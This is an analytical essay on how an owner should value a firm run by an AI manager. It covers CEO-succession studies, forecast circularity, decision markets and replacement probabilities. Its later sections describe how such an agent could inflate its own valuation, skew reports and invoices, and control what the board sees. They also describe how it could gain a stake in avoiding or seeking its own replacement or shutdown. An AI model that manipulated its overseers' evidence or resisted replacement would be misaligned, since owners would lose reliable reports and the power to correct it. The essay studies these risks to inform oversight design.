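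Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, examined 53 sudden deaths of executives. Share prices barely moved on average, but the changes varied more than usual from firm to firm. Prices rose 3.5 percent after the deaths of founders who were chief executives and fell 1.16 percent after those of other chief executives, according to Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*. Their own sample has 149 top executives of listed US firms, 81 of them chief executives, who died suddenly between 1991 and 2008. The average price change over three trading days was −1.22 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price rose in 63 cases, or 42 percent.

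Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected 152 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1980 and 2012. The average change in firm value over four days was small, at −1.02 percent. But a tenth of the firms lost at least 13 percent and another tenth gained at least 11 percent. In an ordinary period of the same length, those cut-offs were −6.1 and 6.4 percent, so the deaths roughly doubled the spread.

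| Group | Average change in share price |
|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executive over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founder | −5.9% |
| Old founder | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of firms | −6.7% |
| Largest third of firms | +1.6% |
| Listed within the last six years | −4.0% |
| Listed for longer | +0.7% |

*Four trading days around the announcement, from Jenter and colleagues.*

A share price that rises when a manager dies implies a negative gap, because investors preferred the likely successor or thought the dead manager was overpaid. Investors seem to have judged the gap fairly well. Over the next three years, the third of firms with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 percentage points less often. But age, size and the other traits that Jenter and colleagues recorded explain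 only a small part of the variation, so an owner can't determine the gap from a table like this one.

### Hospital stays and job changes

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared each firm's results in years when its chief executive was in hospital with its results under the same person in other years. A ten-day stay cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of its average. The absence from work is longer than the stay. Employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who are not hospitalized. The result held for illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, which makes it less likely that poor profits caused the illness.

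The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. Bennedsen and colleagues found that it was larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on educated staff. The firms studied were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020). Some replaced their chief executive after the hospital stay, but the effect also held among firms that did not. The study therefore mainly measures the effect of a manager's absence rather than the difference between two managers.

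Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who moved among about 600 large US firms and spent at least three years at each firm they worked for. They estimated how firms' results varied with the manager, after allowing for lasting differences between firms and for the year. Return on assets was about 3 percentage points higher under a manager in the top quarter and about 3 points lower under one in the bottom quarter.

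Bertrand and Schoar say that these estimates are not causal, because firms choose whom to hire. To check whether changes in policy, such as more borrowing, began before the manager arrived, they repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined three years early. Most of the pattern disappeared. This makes it less likely that the board had already started the changes, though it may have waited for the new manager before making them. A more serious problem is that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not replicate the results in a larger sample, as Jenter and colleagues note.

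We can compare these findings using an invented firm with assets of 100 million that earn 8 percent a year. With no growth and a 10 percent discount rate, the firm is worth 80 million. A hospital stay that costs it 0.5 million in one year lowers that value by about 0.6 percent. Losing a manager who adds 3 percentage points to the return costs 3 million a year. If that manager would have stayed five more years, the firm loses 11.4 million in value, or 14 percent, which is similar to the larger falls after sudden deaths. If the manager would have stayed forever, it loses 30 million, or 38 percent.

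### Forecasts for ten large firms

In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, estimated how replacing the chief executive would change the share prices of ten large US firms. *Fire the CEO* compares keeping the present arrangement with appointing various named successors or an unnamed external hire, described as a veteran of the right calibre. The unnamed hire is the nearest published equivalent of the typical manager in V_H. The forecasts give the difference in share price on August 31, 2027, if the board made the switch immediately.

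| Firm | Unnamed external hire | 80 percent range | Best named option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | +4.4% | −9 to +23 | +3.4% |
| Intuit | +1.5% | −13 to +18 | +3.0% |
| Meta | about 0 | −18 to +16 | +3.4% |
| Bank of America | about 0 | −9 to +9 | +2.2% |
| UnitedHealth | −1.4% | −12 to +8 | about 0 |
| Disney | −2.4% | −16 to +11 | about 0 |
| Apple | −2.6% | −14 to +7 | +2.5% |
| Boeing | −2.6% | −15 to +9 | about 0 |
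| 3M | −3.2% | −15 to +6 | −1.7% |
| Tesla | −23.0% | −61 to +6 | +1.0% |

*Median forecasts, from FutureSearch. The best named option leaves out keeping the present arrangement.*

Except at Tesla, a typical outsider changes the value by less than 5 percent in the median forecast, but every range includes both substantial losses and gains. Several figures also depend on unusual circumstances. Meta's is near zero partly because Mark Zuckerberg would remain chairman with about 61 percent of the votes, so a new chief executive could change little. Adobe's chief executive had already announced that he would leave, so its 4.4 percent is largely the value of hiring a successor without another year of searching.

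The Tesla forecast assumes that Elon Musk gives up all executive roles. If he instead becomes executive chairman and a colleague becomes chief executive, the forecast is a 1 percent gain. The forecast loss therefore comes almost entirely from losing Musk's involvement rather than from changing who holds the title of chief executive.

These forecasts are weaker evidence than the studies of deaths. FutureSearch adjusted its method until repeated runs gave stable results, but stable results can still be wrong. Boards won't make most of these appointments, so nobody can check most of the figures. The models may also have learned from the published research on chief executives, in which case their agreement with it is little evidence that the forecasts are right.

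### What these figures leave out

A share price already reflects the chance that the manager will leave. Suppose a firm is worth 100 million with its manager and 80 million without, and investors see a 25 percent chance that the manager is about to leave. The firm trades at 95 million, so if the manager dies suddenly, its market value falls by 15 million, less than the 20 million difference the manager makes.

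The executives in the study by Nguyen and Nielsen could expect to stay another 5.35 years on average, so the price reaction covers only the value they would have added in that time. V_A is calculated as if the agent will stay indefinitely. At a 10 percent discount rate, a yearly advantage that lasts forever is worth 2.5 times as much as one that lasts 5.35 years. So even if an AI agent's yearly advantage over its successor were the same as a human executive's, its replacement gap would be considerably larger.

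The successors in these studies aren't typical managers either. About 80 percent of new chief executives come from inside the firm, according to research cited in *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026). They know the staff and the customers, and a board has watched them work. A human who takes over from an AI agent may come from outside the firm, in which case V_H should be lower than these studies suggest. But a board can also choose someone better than average, which would raise V_H.

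Price reactions over a few days include only the damage that investors can foresee. If a manager has let equipment wear out or kept an important supplier loyal through personal favours, outsiders may not find out for years. The link between price reactions and later failures shows that investors foresee some of this, but they cannot see the firm's internal records. The forecasts for the ten firms stop after a year, so they also leave out most slow effects.

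A more important limit for an agent's incentives is that none of these studies measures how much a particular investment widens the gap. A gap that is the same whatever the agent does would not affect its ranking of projects, as the algebra for V_A showed. The average gap could be 1 percent even if the gap for a single project, such as the pricing system that only the agent can operate, were huge.

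### Why boards are poorly prepared

In a survey cited by Geelen and Hajda, 49 percent of boards said they could not name a permanent successor if they needed one. Their model shows how this could be a sensible choice rather than negligence. In the model, a firm employs a chief executive and a possible successor, each with either high or low ability. The board learns about the chief executive's ability from the firm's cash flow, and about the successor's by monitoring their work. Monitoring costs money, and the board chooses how closely to do it.

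Let s be the probability, in the board's view, that the successor has high ability, and let V be the value of the firm. The best speed of learning is

(1 / (2√L)) × s(1 − s) × √(second derivative of V with respect to s)

where L measures the cost of learning. If the second derivative is zero or negative, the board doesn't monitor at all. The middle factor is largest when s is one half, because a board that is nearly sure about the successor has little left to learn. The last factor measures how much better information would improve the board's decisions. When the chief executive is performing well, the board is unlikely to need a replacement soon, so this factor is small and the board monitors less.

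But good chief executives also die or leave without warning. Geelen and Hajda's model therefore predicts that succession crises can be worst at firms that seemed best managed. Their example is Coca-Cola, whose chief executive Roberto Goizueta died unexpectedly in 1997 after a successful sixteen-year tenure. The board forced out his chosen successor after 25 months. The paper does not test this pattern statistically, and a few famous cases can't establish it.

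The same reasoning applies strongly to a firm with a successful AI manager. Suppose that training and assessing a human deputy costs 0.2 million a year and would leave the owner 3 million better off if a handover happened that year. The owner gains only if the yearly chance of a handover is above about 7 percent. An owner who is delighted with the agent will probably put the chance below that and save the money. V_H then falls without anyone deciding to make the firm dependent on the agent.

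*Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance*, from the Mendoza College of Business, reports that market reactions to unexpected CEO deaths have grown steadily over six decades. One of the researchers suggests that the swings would probably be smaller if investors knew more about who was next in line.

### Why the gap could be larger for an AI manager

When a chief executive dies, the finance director and the plant managers usually stay, but an AI agent may be doing all of these jobs, including the chief executive's. Bennedsen and colleagues found that the absence of another senior manager did about half as much damage as the absence of the chief executive. If an agent replaces a chief executive and four senior managers, and the effects add up, losing it would do about three times as much damage as losing the chief executive alone. The damage could be greater, because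 colleagues normally cover for an absent manager and none would be left.

Speed also makes a handover harder, because a human has to slow down or simplify systems such as the hourly pricing before understanding them. The agent may also have written small programs and made informal arrangements with suppliers that it never described to anyone, because it didn't need a description to use them.

Pay could widen the gap too. Nguyen and Nielsen estimate that chief executives keep about 65 percent of the extra value they create. If a chief executive creates 10 million more than a replacement would, 6.5 million goes to higher pay, and shareholders lose only 3.5 million when the executive dies. An owner who rents an agent for a flat fee keeps nearly all of the 10 million and loses it when the agent goes. This difference would shrink if the developer raised its price to match the extra value the agent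 creates.

### Why it could be smaller

Unlike a chief executive who has died, an AI agent can work beside its successor for months, answer questions, and be restored from a copy if the successor fails. This should reduce the cost of the transition. For human chief executives, that cost is 1.33 to 2.18 percent of a firm's assets, according to studies cited by Geelen and Hajda. The advantage disappears if the owner must remove the agent because of a dangerous fault or a legal ban, since every copy then becomes unusable too.

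An agent's messages, instructions and calculations can also be stored and searched, while many of a human manager's agreements exist only in memory. A year of logs may be too long for a person to read, but another model can search them for, say, every promise made to a particular customer. The logs are less useful if they record what the agent did but not why.

The gap would shrink most with a successor from the same model family. An owner may be able to replace a model within a day with its next version, which would have nearly the same training, whereas no board can hire a new chief executive that similar to the old one. The firm's value under that successor could be close to V_A. The gap may even be negative, as it probably was for half of the agents in *CEO Arena*.

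All of this helps an AI successor more than a human one. Replacing an AI manager most likely changes the firm's value less than replacing a human chief executive does if a similar model takes over, and more if a human takes over, especially if the AI has run the firm alone for years. This is an inference from the differences between AI and human managers, and no one has tested it.

An owner with many branches could test how much profits depend on the agent by deliberately creating absences like those in the hospital study. The owner would switch the agent off for ten working days in a few randomly chosen branches, put human managers in charge, and compare profits there with profits in the other branches over the following months. Choosing the branches at random would rule out the possibility that poor results caused the absence. Repeating the test every year would show whether the firm was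 becoming harder to run without the agent, although it would still miss damage that takes years to appear.

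## Whether the estimate depends on itself

An owner needs an estimate of V_A to calculate the replacement gap, but V_A can depend on itself. The agent uses V_A to choose its policy, and that policy determines what V_A should be. The agent also produces most of the records from which anyone else would estimate V_A. A board that reads the estimate may dismiss the agent because of it, which changes the firm's value. The circularity between V_A and the policy has a clean mathematical solution, but the agent's influence on the records and the board's reaction to the estimate do not.

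### One consistent answer

Take a firm that earns 10 million a year under the agent, and let money a year from now count for 0.9 times as much as money today. If the current year's profit counts in full, then

V_A = 10 + 0.9 × V_A

V_A appears on both sides of the equation, but only 100 million satisfies it. The agent can reach that answer from any starting guess by repeatedly putting its guess into the right-hand side and taking the result as its new guess. A guess of 200 million becomes 190, then 181. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate is still about 35 million too high after ten updates and takes 44 to come within 1 million. An agent that can simulate the firm accurately does this in moments, but one that updates only when it sees a new year's accounts would still have some of the error from a bad first guess decades later.

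A manager also makes decisions, so V_A needs an estimate for every state the firm could be in, but the argument still works. Suppose the largest difference between two sets of estimates in any state is d. To update an estimate, the agent adds a year's profit to 0.9 times the estimated value of the next state. For any given decision, the two results differ by at most 0.9d, and this remains true when the agent picks the decision that looks best under each set. If both sets are consistent, updating leaves them unchanged, so d cannot exceed 0.9d. This means d must be zero, so there is only one consistent set.

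The discount factor has to be below one, because at exactly one the equation becomes V_A = 10 + V_A, which no number satisfies. The consistent answer is also the firm's value under the best possible decisions. For a frozen policy, the same argument gives a single value for that policy.

### Why learned estimates can stay too high

A real agent learns from limited experience, so its estimates contain errors, and choosing the option with the highest estimate biases them upward. Suppose two expansion plans are each worth 100 million, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 20 million too high or 20 million too low. The agent picks the plan with the higher estimate. That estimate is 80 million if both are too low and 120 million otherwise, so it averages 110 million. The agent then uses it to update its estimates for earlier states, which passes the error on to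 them.

Agents often correct such errors by acting on them. An agent that overvalues a new line of business enters it, earns less than it expected and lowers its estimate. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how planning ahead can prevent this correction. In its toy example, an agent moves through six states towards one of two endings and overestimates the value of one of them. From one starting point, the agent sees the better ending a step ahead, so it always goes there and never visits the overvalued one. The error remains and misleads the agent when it starts from the other side. An agent that didn't plan would have gone straight to the overvalued ending and learned its true value.

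Lin and colleagues found large errors of this kind in TD-MPC2, a form of model predictive control with a learned terminal value. Its estimates exceeded the average result of 100 test episodes by 15 percent for a one-legged robot learning to stand, 231 percent for a trotting dog and 2,159 percent for a running humanoid. Planning makes the agent less sensitive to these errors, so TD-MPC2 still does well on some tasks with badly inflated values. An owner therefore can't conclude from good profits before T that the agent's V_A is right.

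Part of the error can come from valuing the wrong policy. Systems like TD-MPC2 contain a quick policy, which suggests actions and determines the terminal value, and a slower planner, which actually acts. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the error accordingly:

estimate − planner's value = (estimate − quick policy's value) + (quick policy's value − planner's value)

Suppose the estimate is 130 million, while the true value is 90 million under the quick policy and 100 million under the planner. The estimate is 30 million too high because poor estimation adds 40 million and valuing the quick policy instead of the planner subtracts 10 million. More accurate learning would remove only the 40 million. Ye and Elsheikh tested two earlier methods that try to bring the two policies together. On a humanoid running task, their average errors after 2 million steps were 76 and 29 percent. The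 larger error had risen from 55 percent earlier in training, so more experience doesn't reliably help. An AI manager that spends hours on each major decision but values the firm with a quick judgment would have the same mismatch.

In the worst case, estimates grow without limit. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), this can happen when the agent bootstraps, uses a formula or neural network that generalises across states, and learns off-policy (from data that another policy produced).

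Suppose an agent estimates the value of a chain of shops as w times its number of branches, starting with w at 10 million. The branches never earn anything, so w should be zero. The agent learns only from records of the year in which the chain grew from one branch to two. The target for the one-branch chain is 0.9 times the estimate for two branches, or 1.8w, so w rises to 18 million, then 32.4 million, and after ten updates to about 3.6 billion. Records from later years would correct this. If the chain stays at two branches, the target is 1.8w and the estimate is 2w, so each such year lowers w by a tenth, and six such years more than cancel one year of expansion.

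*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an example from 1995 in which a similarly simple linear formula diverges. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a standard method with a linear formula is guaranteed to settle on a good estimate if the data come from the policy that the agent is valuing. This condition matters for an AI manager because a newly installed agent has almost no data of its own, and an owner might train it on records of the previous managers.

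An owner can partly check whether an estimate is inflated without knowing the true value. Each year's estimate should equal that year's profit plus 0.9 times the next year's estimate. If the agent earns 10 million and reports 200 million every year, the sum is 190 million, 10 million short of the estimate. To avoid that shortfall, the agent would have to report 211 million next year and 223 million the year after, so an estimate that keeps climbing while profits stay flat is also a warning.

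### The agent's influence on the evidence

Even an estimate that passes this check can be wrong if the agent has shaped the evidence behind it. With a cash flow of 10 million, a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of 2 percent, the perpetual growth formula gives 125 million. If the agent's sales projections persuade the valuer that growth will be 3 percent, the result is 143 million, although nothing in the firm has changed. Five years before the horizon, that difference is worth about 11 million to the agent, so it could profit even after spending a good deal on persuasive projections.

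The agent can also choose how to present past results. In FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, the forecasts use earnings under standard accounting rules because a new chief executive can easily redefine a company's own "adjusted" earnings. An AI manager could redefine them just as easily. If the valuer interviews staff, many of those interviewed will be people the agent hired and can dismiss.

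Directors may have little independent information to set against this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) models a human chief executive who uses AI for analysis, and argues that such tools may make executives rely less on the board's expertise and change their incentives to share information with the board. If the agent is the chief executive and also writes the board's reports, the directors could know even less, though the paper does not model this case.

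The owner wants the agent to affect the firm's value, so influence is not a problem in itself, but it is hard to separate spending that raises the value from spending that raises only the estimate. One useful test is whether the spending would still be worthwhile if the valuer never heard of it. Replacing a worn-out boiler would be, whereas polishing a growth forecast helps only by raising the estimate.

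The owner can get bank statements and supplier invoices directly from the banks and suppliers. A stronger remedy is to hold back part of the agent's reward until the owner has seen a few years of actual profits after T. But if the owner has replaced the agent by then, those profits also depend on the successor.

### When the forecast decides who manages

A forecast of a firm's value can change that value if the board uses the forecast to decide whether to keep the agent. For example, a board might keep its agent if the forecast is at least 100 million and replace it otherwise. The outcome then depends on what the firm is worth under each manager.

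| Firm | Forecast | Board's decision | Value that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 120 with the agent, 80 without | 120 | Keeps the agent | 120 |
| | 80 | Replaces the agent | 80 |
| Worth 90 with the agent, 105 without | 90 | Replaces the agent | 105 |
| | 105 | Keeps the agent | 90 |

*In millions.*

For the firm that is better off with its agent, either forecast would make itself come true. A forecaster who says 80 million turns out to be exactly right, and the owner loses 40 million without any sign of a mistake. For the firm that is better off without its agent, no single figure can be a correct forecast, because any forecast below 100 million leads to a value of 105 million, and any forecast of 100 million or more leads to 90 million.

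The proof that V_A has one consistent answer fails here because the board's rule contains a jump. In the earlier calculation, raising the estimate by 1 million raised the updated value by only 0.9 million, but here raising the forecast from 99 to 100 million can change the outcome by 40 million. A board could smooth the jump by deciding at random. If it had a two-thirds chance of replacing the agent whenever the forecast was exactly 100 million, the second firm would be worth 100 million on average, so the forecast would be consistent. But replacing the agent for certain would have given the owner 105 million.

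Valuations affect who runs real firms, even when they reflect no news about the manager. In *Do Directors Respond to Stock Mispricing?*, Goldman used a sample of 1,573 US firms to study share-price falls caused when mutual funds had to sell shares to repay their investors. Prices dropped by about 10 percent in the worst cases and recovered the next year. A typical fall of this kind (one standard deviation) raised the chance that the chief executive would be replaced by about 1 percentage point, from a base of 9.7 percent. Firms with mostly independent directors accounted for the effect. Goldman found little evidence that these directors had misread the price and some evidence that they were protecting their own reputations. A board might likewise dismiss an AI manager over a low valuation that the directors didn't believe.

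### What the board needs to know for itself

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses a board trying to learn from a share price that already reflects what traders expect it to decide. In the model, traders know exactly what the firm would earn under its present manager. The board sees the share price and has its own estimate of those earnings, which may be wrong by up to κ in either direction. Replacing the manager would add G to the firm's value. But it would also have a personal downside for the directors, such as a fight with the manager, so they want to do it only if the firm's value under the present manager is below some cutoff.

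Suppose the cutoff is 100 million, G is 15 million for every firm, and no firm has debt. Traders price a firm worth 90 million under its manager at 105 million, because they expect the manager to be replaced. They also price a firm worth 105 million under its manager at 105 million, because they expect no change. A board that sees this price can't tell which firm it has unless its own estimate rules one out. If the estimate can be off by up to 5 million, it will be between 85 and 95 million for the weak firm and between 100 and 110 million for the strong one, so the board can always tell them apart. If it can be off by up to 10 million, an estimate of 97 million could come from either firm.

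Bond and colleagues prove that the board can follow its preferred rule only if κ is less than half of G, which is 7.5 million in the example. If κ is small enough, the board following that rule is the only possible outcome. If κ is just under half of G and the firm has debt, share prices can also support outcomes in which the board replaces managers it would rather keep. If κ is well above half of G, no consistent price exists, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading. When G is the same for every firm, as in the example, the breakdown happens as soon as κ passes 7.5 million.

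The model also resolves the puzzle of the firm worth 90 million with its agent and 105 million without it. A forecast of 105 million is consistent if the board knows enough to tell that the figure already includes the board's plan to replace the agent. But the board still needs information of its own, even though the traders in the model know everything about the firm's prospects. This is a serious problem if the agent controls what the board sees, because κ may then be too large for any market price to help.

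Bond and colleagues consider four remedies:

- **Watching two securities.** A board that follows the price of the firm's debt as well as its shares avoids the outcomes with too many replacements. This doesn't help a board whose own information is poor.
- **Publishing the board's estimate before trading.** This has the same benefit and the same limit. It can also backfire if the people who inform the board become more guarded.
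- **A market on the decision itself.** Traders buy and sell a contract that pays 1 dollar if the board replaces the manager. If the share price is 105 million and the contract trades at 1 dollar, the firm is the weak one. If the contract trades at zero, it is the strong one. This works however poor the board's information is, provided that everyone can verify whether a replacement has happened. With an AI manager, the contract would have to define whether a new version of the same model counts.
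- **Committing to a rule based on the price.** This doesn't achieve the board's preferred outcome. For example, if the board promises to replace the manager whenever the price is below 100 million, no price is consistent for a firm worth between 85 and 100 million under its manager. Other rules avoid this gap, but they make the board act against its own preference over a range at least as wide as G.

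### Markets with and without the chief executive

A more direct solution is to ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this for human managers in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996). He suggested a separate market in each company's shares, whose organiser would cancel all trades if the chief executive did not leave within a year. The price would estimate the company's value under someone else. In *If I Had A Million* (2008), Hanson added a second market, conditional on the chief executive staying, and a third on the chance of departure. He estimated that running these markets for the 500 largest US companies would cost about a million dollars.

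Forecasting the firm's value separately for the case where the agent stays and the case where it is replaced removes the paradoxes in the table. The firm that had no consistent forecast is worth 90 million if the agent stays and 105 million if it is replaced, and both figures are right whatever the board decides. The firm with two self-confirming forecasts is worth 120 million if the agent stays and 80 million if it is replaced, so the board can see that it should keep the agent. If the successor is a typical human, the two forecasts are V_A and V_H. A terminal value that states its continuation policy is therefore safer than a single forecast of the firm's value.

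The price for an unlikely decision may still be wrong. If traders value the second firm at 80 million without its agent, the board keeps the agent and the organiser refunds every trade in that market. A trader who knows the true figure is 105 million earns nothing unless they can move the price far enough to change the decision. This resembles the toy example from Lin and colleagues, where the agent never visited the ending that would have corrected its estimate. FutureSearch cites the lack of trading on unlikely decisions as one reason to use AI forecasters instead of markets.

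The more fundamental objection is that these prices show correlation rather than cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous writer Dynomight imagines Tesla's board using such markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. A low price in the market that assumes Musk is fired might mean that traders think his departure would hurt the company. It might also mean they expect the board to fire him only if the company is already in trouble.

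The error can be large. Suppose an AI-run firm has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden problem. A sound firm is worth 110 million under the agent and 120 million under a successor. A firm with a hidden problem is worth 60 million under the agent and 70 million under a successor. Replacing the agent adds 10 million in both cases. But if the board will replace the agent only after a private audit finds a problem, the firm's price is 110 million if the agent stays and 70 million if it is replaced. Someone who read these prices as cause and effect would conclude that replacement destroys 40 million.

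Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays 1 dollar for heads. The organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds trades on the other. A trader should pay more for coin B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads, because if other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this in general, because what a trader believes about the cancelled cases never affects what the trader earns.

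Hanson accepts that prices can be misleading in such cases, but *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then decides using that information. When Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real market, traders bid coin B well above coin A, but the prices were right by the close, after the organiser had revealed what kind of coin B was. Hanson advises announcing the time of the decision, deciding as soon as the prices are in, and letting people with inside information trade. His post *Decision Selection Bias* constructs a case in which the markets favour keeping a chief executive who should go, but argues that such reversals are rare.

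That post also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes a decision-maker would otherwise make. In the example of the AI-run firm, this lowers the ordinary price with the agent only slightly, from 110 million to 109.4 million. The board would need a separate market that counts only the random rejections. Every firm counted there would have a hidden problem and keep its agent, so the price would be 60 million, and comparing that with 70 million gives the correct gain of 10 million. But trades in that market would be cancelled in 99 percent of cases, so few people would bother to make them.

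Dynomight is right about what these prices measure, and Hanson is right that good timing can reduce the error. For an AI manager, the error depends largely on why the board would dismiss it. A scheduled yearly decision, taken immediately after the forecasts, fits Hanson's conditions fairly well. Traders are misled when the board dismisses the agent after somebody finds a fault in its logs.

The owner of a private firm would probably ask forecasters directly what would happen if the board replaced the agent now, without any new reason to do so. FutureSearch tried this with AI forecasts for eight companies and lists conditions for reading the answers as causal, including that the decision is hard to reverse. But keeping or replacing an AI agent is easy to reverse. If forecasters expect the board to dismiss the agent next month anyway, their estimates for keeping and replacing it will be close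 even when the choice of manager matters a lot. The question should therefore state how long each manager stays.

### Whether V_H and V_L avoid these problems

V_H avoids the circular calculation because a human makes the decisions after T, so the agent's beliefs about V_H don't change the policy used to calculate it. The calculation becomes circular again if the typical successor is another copy of the agent or a person who follows the same model's advice. V_L avoids the problem for a single firm, although buyers' offers depend on their own estimates of what they can earn with the assets and, in a fire sale, on how much cash they have.

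The agent can influence both values. A panel that estimates V_H will read the agent's manuals, so the agent benefits if they make the firm look easy to run, whether or not they work. A trial handover is harder to fake. The agent can manipulate even V_L if the valuer relies on industry averages. The wholesaler in the earlier example recovers 55 percent of the book value of inventory and 72 percent of receivables. If the agent sells goods that cost 0.8 million to a customer who will never pay, and records an invoice for 1 million, V_L loses 0.44 million in inventory and gains 0.72 million in receivables. An appraiser would have to check the individual invoices to notice.

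The board's decision to keep or replace the agent doesn't change V_H, which already assumes a replacement. But a forecast of V_H can affect how well the board prepares for one. Suppose V_H is 95 million if the board trains a deputy and 80 million if it doesn't. A board that reads a forecast of 95 million may consider a handover realistic and pay for the training, while one that reads 80 million may rule out a handover and skip it. In either case, the forecast comes true. The succession model by Geelen and Hajda is consistent with this.

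A forecast of V_L can be self-fulfilling because of how the firm's creditors respond to it. The wholesaler owes 4.8 million, and its assets would bring in 5.77 million after costs in an orderly sale and 4.55 million in a hurried one. Suppliers who expect an orderly sale expect full payment and can wait. Suppliers who expect a hurried sale expect to lose 17 percent of what they are owed, so each has a reason to demand cash at once, and together they may force the hurried sale. If the firm owed less than 4.55 million, even a hurried sale would pay everyone in full, and suppliers would have much less reason to panic.

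## Whether to count the chance that the agent is replaced

Even with separate forecasts of V_A and V_H, the owner still has to decide what goes into the agent's objective. If nobody knows who will run the firm after T, a natural choice is to weight the two values by their probabilities. Let p be the chance that a human takes over at T. The terminal value is then

TV_T = (1 − p) × V_A + p × V_H

which equals V_A minus p times the replacement gap. An owner who might also close the firm can add V_L with its own probability. Suppose for now that nothing the agent does can change p.

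### The break-even in the three-project example

Project A, the system that only the agent can operate, is worth 30 million if the agent stays and 2 million if a human takes over. If p is the chance that a human takes over, Project A's weighted value is 30 − 28p million. Project B, the documented process and brand, is worth 18 million if the agent stays and 16 million if a human takes over, so its weighted value is 18 − 2p million.

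| Chance of replacement | Project A | Project B | Hold cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 18.0 | 10 |
| 20% | 24.4 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 46% | 17.1 | 17.1 | 10 |
| 60% | 13.2 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 16.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 16.0 | 10 |

*Weighted value at the horizon, in millions.*

The two projects are worth the same when 30 − 28p = 18 − 2p, which gives p = 12/26, or about 46 percent. When p is higher than that, the agent chooses Project B. When p is above 71 percent, Project A is worth less than the cash it costs.

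The owner doesn't need a precise estimate of p. If the owner estimates 40 percent and the true chance is 50 percent, the agent builds Project A, which is worth 16 million on average, while Project B is worth 17 million. Leaving p out can cost much more. If the true chance is 80 percent, an agent that uses V_A builds Project A and the owner loses 8.8 million on average.

A handover can also come later than T. Suppose that at T, and at the start of every later year, there is the same chance h that a human takes over for good. Suppose also that each project earns its V_A in equal yearly amounts and is worth its V_H whenever the handover comes. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the correct weight on V_H is 1.1h / (0.1 + h). A yearly chance of 10 percent gives V_H a weight of 55 percent, and a yearly chance of just over 7 percent is enough to make Project B the better choice. So an owner who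 thinks replacement is unlikely in any given year may still be wrong to use V_A.

### An accurate forecast that gives the agent a stake in p

The case for weighting the terminal value by the chance of replacement is that it gives an honest forecast of what the owner will receive. Share prices already reflect the chance that the manager will leave. In 1989, for example, news broke of a Pennsylvania bill that would make managers harder to remove by restricting takeovers. According to research that Damodaran cites, share prices of firms based in the state fell by 6.9 percent between the first news report and the bill's introduction.

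A weighted average does leave out risk. At p = 40 percent, Project A averages 18.8 million and Project B 17.2 million, but Project A has a 40 percent chance of leaving the owner with only 2 million. Someone whose whole wealth is in the firm might sensibly prefer Project B.

The case against weighting is that it gives the agent a reason to care about p. Once the agent has built Project A, each percentage point of p lowers its terminal value by 0.28 million, compared with 0.02 million for Project B. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that the possibility that people will override an agent acts as a discount on almost any goal it pursues, including a harmless one. The argument depends on the agent treating its goal as settled and not expecting an override to correct its mistakes. Clark adds that if the agent has no worthwhile way to reduce the chance of an override, the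 discount gives it something to regret but no incentive to act.

An agent with a negative replacement gap would have reason to get itself replaced, by analogy with a theorem discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The theorem is about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what happens without one, and causes the press if it prefers what happens after it.

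The objection applies when the board's decision depends on what the agent does. It doesn't apply if p is beyond the agent's control, for example because a law sets the date on which a human must take over.

### What Sarsa and Q-learning count

Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar choice when people sometimes overrule an agent while it is learning. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the value of each action in each state by bootstrapping, but they use different targets:

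- Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action that actually occurs)

Suppose the firm has Project A at T, and the next decision is worth 30 million if the agent makes it and 2 million if a human does. Without discounting, Q-learning uses 30 million in its target even when a human has taken over. Sarsa uses the figure for whoever actually made the decision, so its estimate averages 16 million if p is 50 percent. Q-learning therefore corresponds to V_A and Sarsa to the probability-weighted value, but only approximately, because most of this research concerns interruptions after which the agent resumes control.

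Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. These interruptions halve the average reward for carrying, so a robot that counts them has more reason to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They call an agent safely interruptible if its policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupted it while it was learning.

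They prove that Q-learning has this property under several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and the agent's learning rate falls at a suitable speed.
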